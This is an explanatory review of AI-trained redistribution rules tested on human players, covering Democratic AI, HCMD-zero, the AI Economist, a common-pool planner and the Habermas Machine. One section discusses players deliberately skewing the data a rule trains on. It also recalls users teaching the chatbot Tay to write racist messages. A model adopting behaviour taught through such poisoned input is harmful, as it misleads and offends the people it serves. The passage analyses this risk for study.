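HCRM's advantage also varied with the players' endowments. It won about two thirds of the votes when tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53% in the two most unequal settings combined. Its lead there came entirely from head players, who gave it 50 of their 73 votes. Tail players gave it 106 of their 219 votes, so slightly more than half preferred the rule that neglected the head player, despite the smaller fund. With equal endowments the two rules were nearly tied, at 71 votes to 77.

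Koster and colleagues infer that human data "may be crucial" for this kind of design, but the results support a more modest claim. Imitating people helped in some settings and made little difference in others, and the comparison involved only one trained version of the rational alternative. A simulation with more realistic self-interested players might have done better.

### Human referees

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game and trained them as referees. Each referee practised on three ten-round games with virtual players, learned their vote total after each game, and later played a shorter refresher. The referees also took a 14-question quiz twice, averaging 94.6% the second time. They then divided the fund among four real players in each round and earned £2 for every vote they received.

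All groups had endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4). The researchers chose this setting because it had been difficult for HCRM, and because tail players with only 2 coins have few choices. The 244 new players played ten rounds under a human referee and ten under HCRM, in varying order.

A computer can divide a fund instantly, and players might have preferred HCRM for saving them time. The researchers therefore delayed its decisions by amounts taken from people's response times in a pilot. HCRM ended up slightly slower than the human referees, averaging 40 seconds per decision to their 33, so speed probably did not help it.

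The published text gives HCRM's share of the vote as 62.4%. Some players dropped out before voting, and the charts show that HCRM won 138 of the 219 votes cast, or 63.0%. In the 43 groups where everyone finished, its share was 62.2%. HCRM's support again came mostly from the tail players, who gave it 113 of their 163 votes. Head players gave it 25 of their 56 votes, so most of them preferred the human.

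The human referees' payouts depended less on players' contributions than HCRM's did. The referees were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of their few coins. They did this even though, unlike HCRM, they could remember earlier rounds and reward or punish players accordingly.

Koster and colleagues consider trained referees a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the referees had about an hour of training, while the planner had millions of simulated games. The referees also had to improvise, making every decision by hand, and nobody asked them to write down a rule. The best rule that people had already worked out was liberal egalitarian division, which is based on ideas from political philosophy. In the same setting, it won 160 of 332 votes (48%) against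 HCRM, compared with 37% for the referees, so HCRM did not clearly beat it.

### How far the results reach

The samples were large for an experiment of this kind. But the participants were all online workers from Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the analysis of Experiments 2 and 3 excluded games that someone had left early. If people who disliked a referee were more likely to leave, the remaining votes would be somewhat too favourable to it.

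The game was also narrow, because every vote took place in a group of four with at most one richer player, although endowments had varied more in the pilot games. A rule that appeals to the majority might look very different in a group with several rich players and one poor one.

Because chance determined who was rich, players probably found it easier to accept a rule that corrected for endowments. People might judge the same rule differently if they had worked for their starting coins.

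Koster and colleagues note that players learned each rule by playing ten rounds under it, and might have voted differently if they had read a description instead. They add that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which one was human. Outside the laboratory, voters usually hear a policy described before they experience it, and they normally know who proposed it.

The researchers released the data from the first three experiments, along with a notebook by Koster and colleagues for analysing them. There seems to be no independent replication or reanalysis so far. Anyone with the data could check how many groups gave HCRM an outright majority, and whether its defeat at (10, 2, 2, 2) is still statistically significant when the test accounts for correlated votes within a group.

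## HCMD-zero: training a rule by elections against itself

HCRM trained against a rival that researchers had chosen, and its virtual players imitated people who had played under other rules. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to train a rule without a chosen rival and to collect human data under each new version of the rule. HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design, and "zero" refers to starting without prior knowledge of what a good rule looks like. Most of the team had also worked on Democratic AI, and they used almost the same game.

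### Modelling people under untried rules

A planner needs to know how people will respond to a rule they have not yet played under. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of human-centred mechanism design.

If every recorded game used equal division, the records would contain nobody who contributed two coins and got nothing back. A virtual player's next move in that situation would therefore be a guess, and a planner optimized to win votes may well exploit a bad one.

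HCMD-zero deals with this by changing the rule a little at a time and recording new players after each change. Democratic AI also used several cycles of data collection and training, but HCMD-zero makes this repetition a defined algorithm with a test for when to stop.

### One round of training

The first rule comes from an untrained network with random internal parameters, so it divides the fund more or less arbitrarily. Each round of training then has four steps:

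1. New groups of four play two ten-round games with the same endowments. Identical copies of the current rule run both games, and each player votes for the game she preferred.
2. The researchers retrain the virtual players, and a separate model of how people vote, on the data from all rounds so far.
3. The planner improves the rule in simulated elections against a copy of itself.
4. The researchers hold simulated elections between all the versions so far. They stop when later versions no longer have a meaningful advantage.

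A vote between two identical rules is still informative because people do not play the same way twice. Suppose the head player pays in 8 coins a round in the first game and 2 in the second. The fund is larger in the first game, so the tail players probably receive more. If people in many groups vote for games like the first one, the vote model will score such games higher, and the planner can search for rules that produce more of them.

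Balaguer and colleagues attribute the differences between the two games entirely to randomness in people's behaviour. But some of the differences may reflect what players had learned by the second game. Players also expected the rule to change between games, but in training it never did, so the same rule would have come back whichever game won the vote.

In Democratic AI, the researchers wrote the virtual players' voting formula themselves, based on relative payout. HCMD-zero instead fits a formula to the recorded votes. The formula scores each game with a weighted sum of 120 numbers (four players' endowments, contributions and payouts over ten rounds). As in Democratic AI, a logistic function turns the difference between two games' scores into a voting probability.

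A weighted sum is itself an assumption about what people value, the kind Balaguer and colleagues wanted to avoid. Endowments are the same in both games, so they cancel out when the formula compares the scores. An extra coin therefore affects a player's vote equally whether the player started with 2 coins or 10. Such a formula cannot reproduce relative payout, which was the best predictor of votes in the Democratic AI pilot sessions.

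The virtual players are similar to the earlier ones but smaller, because there was less data. The paper's list of their inputs leaves out payouts, presumably by mistake, since without payouts as an input the virtual players could not respond to a change in the rule.

As in Democratic AI, the planner has no memory of earlier rounds and cannot tell players apart by number. An election between two identical copies of the rule has an expected result of 50%, so training cannot rely on the result alone. It instead follows the gradient of one copy's expected votes while holding the other copy fixed.

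The researchers limited the planner to 2,000 updates in each round except the last, which had 10,000. More updates per round would have taken the rule further from anything the recorded players had experienced, so the virtual players would have had to extrapolate more. Fewer updates would have required more rounds and therefore more payments to participants.

### Seven rounds and a final vote

Training took seven rounds, with 73, 45, 51, 101, 53, 49 and 42 groups, for a total of 414 groups, or 1,656 people. Participants earned $18 an hour on average, and the study cost about $40,000.

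The results suggest that people's behaviour changed along with the rule. Balaguer and colleagues measured how well each round's virtual players predicted contributions in other rounds. On the games from round 4, the round 2 model's error was apparently 23.3% higher than the round 4 model's, and the round 3 model's error was 13.8% higher. Part of each gap must be due to the round 4 model having trained on those same games. The round 3 model had also trained on more data than the round 2 model, which would have helped it even if people's behaviour had not changed.

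Over the seven rounds the rule came to resemble HCRM, including in its low payouts to players who contributed little. For example, when the tail players had 8 coins and paid in only 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund under the round 4 rule and 6.1% under the round 7 rule.

The researchers then recruited new players to compare the final rule with liberal egalitarian division, which had been HCRM's closest rival. HCMD-zero's rule won 54.3% of the votes, almost the same as HCRM's 54.5%. The evidence is weaker than HCRM's because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06, after allowing for links between votes in the same group). HCMD-zero's rule won at least half of the votes at every level of tail endowment. Groups contributed about the same amount under both rules, with a similar balance between productivity and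 equality, so a larger fund does not explain the small lead.

One comparison with a borderline result is too little to support Tacchetti and colleagues' later description of the rule as more popular than "strong baseline social planning policies conceived by humans". The rule's similarity to HCRM is more informative, because it suggests that HCRM's harsh treatment of low contributions did not depend on the rival that researchers had picked for it. But the two studies shared a game, a network design and most of their researchers, so they are not independent. Nobody seems to have put the two rules to a vote against each other.

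Balaguer and colleagues also report that HCMD-zero needed about a quarter of the data, with 1,242 ten-round games compared with 4,809 earlier ones. The 1,242 total counts three games for each of the 414 groups, although players voted after two. Some of the 4,809 games included dropouts.

### Winning without improving

A rule that keeps beating its former self is not necessarily getting better. Suppose three selfish voters divide 100 coins by majority vote, starting with 50 each for the first two:

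| Current division | Challenger | Voters who gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | First and third |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 45, 55) | Second and third |
| (0, 45, 55) | (50, 50, 0) | First and second |

The challenger wins every time, and after three elections the voters are back where they started. No other division would end the cycle, because a challenger can always take one voter's coins and share them between the other two, who will then vote for the change.

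In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result. When options differ along several dimensions, usually no option beats all the others, and a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. Tax schedules have the same problem, and economists who study votes on them often consider only a narrow family of schedules in which one beats all the others.

HCMD-zero's fourth step gives some protection because it compares all the versions so far, not just the latest two. In the example, this comparison would show that (0, 45, 55) loses to (50, 50, 0), and training would stop. But the researchers would then have a division no better than the two before it.

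Balaguer and colleagues do not discuss majority cycles, but the structure of their game probably makes them less likely. The planner cannot favour a player because of her player number, so three tail players who contribute the same amounts always receive the same payouts. These players hold three of the four votes. If they all vote for the rule that pays them most, the majority always ranks the rules in the same order, by payout, and no cycle can arise.

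But tail players often contribute different amounts, and then the cycle can return. One rule might pay 50 coins each to the highest and middle contributors, another 60 to the highest and 40 to the lowest, and a third 45 to the middle and 55 to the lowest. None of these rules refers to a player's number, but if contributions stay the same, they produce the three divisions in the table. Each rule then loses to the next, and the last loses to the first.

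In practice, players would change their contributions in response to the rule. If the lowest contributor got the largest payout, players would compete to give less, and there would soon be very little to divide. The total in the example is fixed at 100 coins, but in the public goods game a rule that wins votes by taking from one player may shrink the fund for everyone. This favours rules that keep people contributing and limits how much a challenger can gain by changing which player it takes from. Cycles are therefore less likely, but still possible.

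After round 7, Balaguer and colleagues compared the starting rule and the seven later versions with one another, using 100 simulated games for each pair. Later versions won steadily more votes against earlier ones, and no cycle appeared. But the voters were virtual players from round 7, the same models that the final rule had trained on, which gave that rule an advantage. The claim that each round made the rule more popular with people therefore rests on simulation. Asking new players to choose between, for example, the round 4 and round 7 rules would have tested it directly.

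### Players who know they are training the rule

Like Democratic AI, HCMD-zero is vulnerable to players who try to influence the rule they are training. For instance, a player who expected to be rich under the final rule could stop contributing whenever her payout fell slightly. The virtual players would then imitate a head player who gives up easily, and the planner would treat head players more generously. She would lose some coins now in return for a better rule later. With only 42 to 101 groups per round, a few dozen people acting together might have a noticeable effect.

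Tacchetti and colleagues distinguish manipulation of the training process from the more familiar risk that someone learns to exploit a finished rule. They argue that it has no direct parallel in computer vision or language models, but this claim seems too strong. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to write racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day.

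Treiman and colleagues also tested whether people change their behaviour when they know it will train an AI system. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI system they would meet in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers alike.

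Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen offer, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents. But the effect also appeared in a second experiment, in which only other people would encounter the AI system.

The same researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, for *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). They again found that people rejected unfair offers in order to teach fairness. When participants later repeated the task, those who had trained an AI system kept up the new behaviour, even though the researchers had told them their choices would no longer train anything.

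People do not seem to be calculating their own advantage when they do this. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes a game in which participants could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. Those who were training the AI system still tended to reject them.

These were two-player bargaining games, so the size of any effect in HCMD-zero is unknown. But the findings suggest that the data could change without anyone trying to cheat. If a government designed a real policy this way, it would presumably have to tell people what their choices were for, and that alone might change their choices. Recruiting new people for each round, as HCMD-zero did, at least prevents habits from carrying over.

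A planner could try to anticipate dishonest players. In the mathematical model in *Learning to Lead* (2025), a principal announces how she will respond to each possible report, and an agent then makes the report that benefits him most, whether or not it is true. The theory assumes that the agent is rational, an assumption HCMD-zero was designed to avoid.

### Nested training

Players adapt to a rule even when they aren't trying to manipulate it. If the planner adapts at the same speed, it is always responding to behaviour that players have already abandoned, and training may never converge. Nested training, also called bilevel optimization, avoids this by keeping the rule fixed while the players learn and changing it only afterwards.

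Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a planner this way with simulated players. In the inner loop, players start with random strategies and repeatedly adjust them to increase their own earnings under a fixed rule. The outer loop then updates the rule to raise

*R*(rule, players at step 1) + *R*(rule, players at step 2) + … + *R*(rule, players at the last step),

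where *R* is the planner's reward. New random players then start again under the updated rule. Because the sum covers every step, a rule gets credit for teaching players quickly as well as for where they end up.

Each update to the rule depends on how a change would affect the players' learning. If the planner has access to the players' internal workings, it can calculate that effect by differentiating through all their learning steps. Otherwise it can use an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered versions of the rule, each with its own inner loop, and moves the parameters towards the versions that did best. In twelve simple two-player games, both methods matched the best of the standard strategies the researchers tried, and did clearly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

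The researchers also applied the method to a public goods game, with the players' average earnings as the planner's reward. They reported that the resulting rule produced higher earnings than equal, random or proportional division, both in simulation and with people. The human test involved 236 groups with endowments in the ratio 10 to 5 to 4 to 3. Many people dropped out and were replaced by bots that acted randomly. The researchers discarded the bots' responses, which made up 39% of the total, but many of the remaining players had been in groups with a bot.

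*The Good Shepherd* trained its rule without human data, on players much like the "rational players" in Democratic AI. The planner trained on those rational players lost a vote to HCRM. The players in *The Good Shepherd* did not vote, and a rule can raise earnings without being the one people would choose.

HCMD-zero has a similar nested structure, with real people in the inner loop. They respond to a fixed rule, and the planner changes it before the next group arrives. *The Good Shepherd*'s planner went through 5,000 inner loops in the public goods game, whereas HCMD-zero could run only seven rounds with people, so it needed to do most of its training with virtual players between rounds. Balaguer and colleagues accept that the method is suitable only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people. They suggest limiting the possible rules in advance or starting from a rule trained in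 simulation.

Balaguer and colleagues presented both papers at the same workshop in 2022. Nested training has developed considerably since then, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that specialists recommend it as the main way to stabilize this kind of training. Much of the newer work uses artificial players:

- *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) gives the planner a learned model of the population. In one test, it chose sites for five facilities on a grid used by eight simulated agents.
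- In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one language model adjusts the instructions, feedback and tools of another, which writes strategies for players in social dilemmas.
- *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a leader who sets incentives for several followers, each with a planning problem of its own.

No later study seems to have repeated HCMD-zero's elections with human voters. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* again trained a planner on virtual players and then tested it with people, but the planner's reward was the players' total surplus, not their votes.

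## Planners trained for welfare and then compared with what people prefer

In Democratic AI and HCMD-zero, players' votes defined a good outcome. Researchers can instead choose the goal, train a planner to reach it, and then test whether people like the result. The AI Economist, a simulated tax planner, was trained to promote a mix of productivity and equality. A later planner was trained to increase the total earnings of four people sharing a common pool, and players in that study also rated the rules they had played under.

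### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Workers differ in skill, and some come to specialize in building while others sell them materials. A planner network sets the income tax rates, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. The planner's reward is productivity (total income before tax) multiplied by equality, which rises as the Gini coefficient falls. Because the two are multiplied, the planner cannot score well by making everybody equally poor.

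The workers and the planner learn at the same time, without any human data. The researchers compared the learned tax with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. They reported that the learned tax achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity, even though the simulated workers had learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. With paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the learned tax was about as good as Saez's on this trade-off, and better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. Both measures describe how participants fared in the game, not whether they would have voted for the tax.

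Tacchetti and colleagues report in their review that the marginal tax rate was above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. They call this regressive and doubt that voters would accept it.

The rates look harsher than their effect because workers get the revenue back in equal shares. Suppose a tax takes 80% of the first 20 coins a worker earns and 50% of anything above that. A worker who earns 20 coins pays 16, and one who earns 100 pays 56. Each then receives 36 coins, half of the 72 collected, so they end with 40 and 80. The poorer worker's income has doubled, but many voters would still object to an 80% tax on low wages. The planner's reward included no penalty for taxes that people would reject.

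Five of the researchers continued the work in *The AI Economist* (2021). In one layout of the simulated world, the learned tax beat Saez's on equality times productivity by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. The best tax differed between scenarios, so none of the schedules is general advice. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applied the approach to pandemic policy. The researchers called this work a proof of concept and did not endorse using its policies in reality. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner.

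### A pool that can run out

Several of the Democratic AI researchers went on to study a fund that carries over from one round to the next. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, published in 2025, four players share a pool that starts at 200 coins. In each round, the planner offers each player part of the pool, and the player decides how much of it to keep and how much to return. Every returned coin grows by a factor of 0.4, so it adds 1.4 coins to the pool. The pool can never hold more than 200 coins, and it cannot recover from zero. If it holds *R* coins at the start of a round, it holds

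min(200, *R* − total offered + 1.4 × total returned)

at the start of the next one. The game lasts 40 rounds, and the surplus is the number of coins that the four players keep over the whole game.

If the planner always offers the entire pool, players must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to maintain its size. Starting from a full pool, they can keep about 57 coins between them in every round, or nearly 2,300 over the game. If they keep everything in the first round, they share 200 coins and the game ends. But each player is tempted to keep more than her share of those 57 coins, because under equal division a coin she returns adds 1.4 coins to the next pool but only 0.35 of a coin to her own next offer.

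Players did not know how many rounds there would be. The researchers paid them according to their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had less reason to take everything near the end.

The trained planner's rivals were three rules from a single family. After an equal first round, a player's offer is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*,

where *c* is what she returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned. The rule is equal division if *w* = 1 and proportional division if *w* = 0. The researchers also tested a mixed rule with *w* = 0.5.

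Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study, reproduce a screen from a first round. Each player received 50 coins, and they returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool therefore fell from 200 coins to 58.8, and the three rules would have divided it as follows:

| Player | Returned | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
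| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| Players 2 and 3 (each) | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| Player 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

Under proportional division, players 2 and 3 would get nothing. They would then have nothing to return, so they would get nothing in any later round either. The researchers call this a poverty trap.

A player can also fall into the trap gradually. If she returns 60% of each offer while the others return 80%, her share of the pool drops from 25% to under 2% in ten rounds. After 15 rounds, her offer is less than one coin even if the pool is full. Because players could return only whole coins, she could then return nothing and would be permanently excluded.

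### Training for total surplus

The researchers followed the same steps as in Democratic AI, starting from 537 recorded games, but rewarded the planner for the total surplus over 40 rounds. Unlike HCRM, this planner had a memory of earlier rounds, and it could leave part of the pool undistributed.

The researchers picked four saved versions of the virtual players that produced a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low one under random division, rather than choosing only by how well they predicted people's moves. This seems to have done no harm, because simulated games closely matched the later human games in surplus, inequality and how long the pool lasted.

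Experiment 1 had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of the three hand-written rules and 40 under the trained planner:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

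The paper says that 65% of the trained planner's games lasted to the end and that "55% of these" still had all four players. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and no whole number out of 26 rounds to 55%. The 55% more likely refers to all 40 games, which would be 22 games.

Surplus under the trained planner was about 150% higher than under proportional division, the best of the other rules. The pool lasted about as long under both, but proportional division usually sustained it by driving players out. The last player left has nobody to free-ride on and a strong incentive to maintain the pool. The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients, mainly because their pools tended to collapse early and leave everyone with little.

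Among the trained planner's games that lasted to the end, those with a higher surplus tended to be more equal (the correlation between surplus and inequality was −0.5). Under proportional division, that correlation was 0.69. The planner's training did not reward equality, but in this game a group earns more if all its members stay in and keep returning coins.

### What the network had learned

The trained planner's offers depended heavily on the size of the pool. When the pool was low, the planner offered most of it to the players who had returned the most. As the pool filled, the offers became more equal.

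To check that the pool itself caused the change, the researchers ran simulated games in which they misreported the pool's size to the network. When they reported a tenth of the real size, the network divided the coins much as proportional division would. When they exaggerated the size, its offers became more equal.

The planner also treated free riders differently than the hand-written rules did. A player who returned nothing typically got no offers for one to five rounds, then a generous offer that let her start contributing again. Proportional division would have excluded her permanently, and equal division would not have penalized her. The researchers compare the planner's approach to "generous tit-for-tat", a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that punishes defection but soon returns to cooperation.

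Under proportional division, each offer depends on what the player returned one round earlier. The trained planner's offers were most closely related to what the player returned later in the same round. The researchers take this to mean that generous offers encouraged people to return more. But part of the link is automatic, because a player who receives more coins can return more.

According to the preprint's supplement, the trained planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, so not every exclusion was a response to free riding. Those players would have had no obvious way to work out what they had done wrong. The simpler rule that the researchers wrote later did not exclude players in this situation.

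### A one-line substitute

The researchers wanted a rule that they could explain to players, so they tried to reproduce the network's main features with the formula for the hand-written rules. Instead of fixing *w*, they let it depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)^*k*.

They tested many values of *k* on the virtual players and chose the one with the highest surplus, which was 22. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

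| Coins in the pool | Weight on equal division (*w*) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

An excluded player gets less than one coin, and so cannot return anything, until the pool reaches about 169. Meanwhile, the remaining players rebuild the pool. In simulations, sharing more equally earlier worked less well because readmitted players got too few coins to take part properly.

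The rule needs no memory beyond the previous round. It also makes the network's varied exclusions predictable, because readmission depends only on the pool.

Experiment 2 tested the simple rule, the trained planner and proportional division on 40 new groups each. The simple rule and the trained planner both produced a higher surplus than proportional division, with no significant difference between them. The simple rule produced a lower Gini coefficient than either of the others. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the trained planner, although the virtual players had never been trained on games played under that rule.

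For Experiment 3, the researchers added 453 games to their records, trained new virtual players on all 990, and used them to train a second planner. They tested this planner against the simple rule, with 80 groups each. The new planner produced a higher surplus (p < 0.05), but the surplus was shared more equally under the simple rule (p < 0.001).

The paper shows the averages only in charts, but its test statistics indicate how large these differences are. In a random pairing of one group from each side, the group under the new planner would have the higher surplus about 61% of the time, and the group under the simple rule would have the more equal result about 76% of the time. In this experiment, replacing the network with one line of arithmetic reduced surplus a little and inequality considerably.

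### Similar results, different ratings

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The statements included that the "manager" (the players' name for the planner) had a fair policy, that the policy was easy to understand, and that the player would like to play with this manager again.

Each player played under only one manager, and those who had the simple rule rated it clearly higher than the other players rated the network. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. This surprised the researchers, given how much surplus the network produced. They report the average ratings only in charts and don't state the size of the gap. Because no player chose between the two rules, the ratings cannot show what share of the vote the simple rule would have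 won.

Even so, two rules that earned players about the same amount were not equally popular. A researcher who looked only at surplus would have had no reason to choose the simple rule in Experiment 2 and would have chosen the network in Experiment 3.

Total surplus can also be a poor guide to popularity because it doesn't reflect who gets the coins. Suppose one rule produces 1,600 coins, split 700, 350, 300 and 250, and another produces 1,500, with 375 for each player. The first has the higher surplus, but three of the four players do better under the second. Training on votes would reward a planner for finding the second rule. The researchers could also have included equality in the reward. When they did so in simulations, giving equality more weight reduced both inequality and the surplus.

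The simple rule may have been popular partly because its results were more equal and the network's exclusions were puzzling. But the researchers also explained the two rules differently. They told players under the simple rule that the manager would give flowers (the game's name for coins in the pool) to everyone when there were many, and favour those who had returned the most when there were few. They told players under the network only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a message they describe as "intentionally less informative".

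The ratings compare an explained rule with a largely unexplained one. People who have read how a rule works will find it easier to understand, and they may also consider it fairer. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the explanation, the researchers could have given some players the simple rule with only a statement of its goal, and given others at least a rough description of the network's typical behavior.

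Experiment 4 showed that people can do well under a rule that nobody has explained to them. Eighty new groups played three consecutive games under either the second network or proportional division. The researchers told players under proportional division that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but surplus was still higher under the network in all three games. Between the first game and the third, surplus rose under the network and fell under proportional division. The experiment did not include the simple rule, so it did not test whether experience would have narrowed the gap in popularity.

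### Interpretability and consent

Tacchetti and colleagues argue that social policies gain legitimacy from being transparent and interpretable, and that deep networks offer only weak guarantees of either. Publishing the code and data, as the AI Economist's researchers did, lets experts check a system but does not give a taxpayer the reason her rate has changed. The Democratic AI researchers instead restricted their network from the start by giving HCRM no memory. The common-pool researchers trained a less restricted network and then looked for a simple rule that behaved like it.

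In the common-pool game, a restricted network might have been enough. The researchers also trained a version of their first planner without memory, which was only slightly less effective and was easier to interpret.

The argument for making interpretability a condition of consent is that people cannot agree to a rule without knowing what it will do to them. Players who have tried a rule for 40 rounds know how it treated them in those rounds, but not what it would do if the pool were lower or they returned less. An excluded player can work out from the simple rule why she got nothing and how full the pool must be before she gets another offer, but she can't work out either under the network.

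A network that nobody can interpret would undermine safeguards that people rely on when they do not understand the rules they live under. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, and most accept it because they trust the institutions behind it, or can at least vote out the politicians responsible. But an accountant can work out from the code what a client owes, and a court can decide whether an official applied it correctly, because they can follow the rules even if most taxpayers cannot.

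A simple explanation can also leave out the most important detail. Players in Experiments 2 and 3 read that the manager would be generous when there were "a lot of flowers", but not that this meant a nearly full pool. A player who saw 150 coins out of 200 might reasonably have expected a fairly equal division, but the rule was still more than 99% proportional at that point. The researchers asked players whether the policy was easy to understand, but did not test whether they could predict its offers. Such ratings may also partly reflect how much people liked a rule, as HCRM's transparency ratings may have. A short quiz on what the manager would offer next would have measured understanding better.

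Training a planner and then simplifying it can produce rules that are harder to justify to the people affected. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, applied this method to simulated populations whose members share many small, overlapping pools with their neighbours. In one type of network, cooperation fell to almost zero under equal division but rose to nearly 100% under the trained planner. The researchers then replaced the planner with a simpler rule that did almost as well. This rule protects people with few connections from running out of resources, rewards contributions among those with a moderate number, and redistributes resources away from the best connected.

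That rule is fairly easy to state, but it treats people differently depending on how many neighbours they have. Someone with many connections might understand it and still reject it. Oin and colleagues tested it only on simulated individuals, which switch between cooperating and defecting according to a fixed formula, so the results don't show whether people would consider the rule fair.

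## The Habermas Machine: group statements written by AI and ranked by people

The Habermas Machine lets people suggest changes, whereas players in the redistribution games could only vote on a rule or rate it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn several people's written opinions into draft statements that the whole group might endorse. The group ranked the drafts, criticized the winner and then voted on revised versions.

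The researchers named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. But the members of a group write privately to the system and never talk to each other. The system acts like a mediator who meets the parties to a dispute one at a time.

### Simulated and real elections

A group usually had five members, all living in the UK, who discussed three questions in about an hour. One question was whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through the following steps:

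1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model receives all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Only the winner of this simulated election survives.
4. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated election to produce several surviving statements.
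5. The members rank the survivors in a real election, using the same voting rule.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and again holds simulated elections to decide which ones to show.
7. The members rank the revised statements, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one. Both of these votes are real.

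Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the members ranked four statements, each the winner of its own simulated election. The system therefore discarded 60 of 64 drafts before anyone saw them. If the predictions were wrong, the draft the group would have liked best could have been among those 60.

### Predicting what people will endorse

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward model that predicts rankings has 1.4 billion. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

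Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated as high quality. They trained the reward model on pairwise comparisons taken from participants' rankings. The reward model gives each statement a score that depends on the question and on what a particular member wrote. As in Democratic AI, a logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the member prefers one statement to the other.

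Democratic AI used reinforcement learning to search for one rule for everybody, while the Habermas Machine runs a new, much smaller search for each group.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. A statement that beats every other in two-way votes wins. If there is a majority cycle, the method compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.

The researchers chose the Schulze method because identical drafts cannot split the vote under it. Suppose three of five members favour a tax rise, and three drafts support it in almost the same words. The other two members prefer the only draft that opposes it. If each member voted for just one draft, the three supporters might each choose a different one, and the opposing draft would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, the opposing draft cannot win because it loses 3–2 to each of the others.

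An earlier version of the system combined predicted approval scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described a family of formulas for doing this. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of *n* members, the group's score for a statement is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

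The parameter α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied members. With α = 0, *W* is the average score. As α grows without limit, *W* approaches the lowest score in the group. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so *W* is defined there as the geometric mean.

For example, suppose four members would rate one draft 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a second draft 5. The first draft has the higher average (5.8 versus 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (5 versus 4.7) and the higher minimum (5 versus 1).

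Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas in either average agreement or the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. They suggest that the drafts with the highest average scores already took minority views into account.

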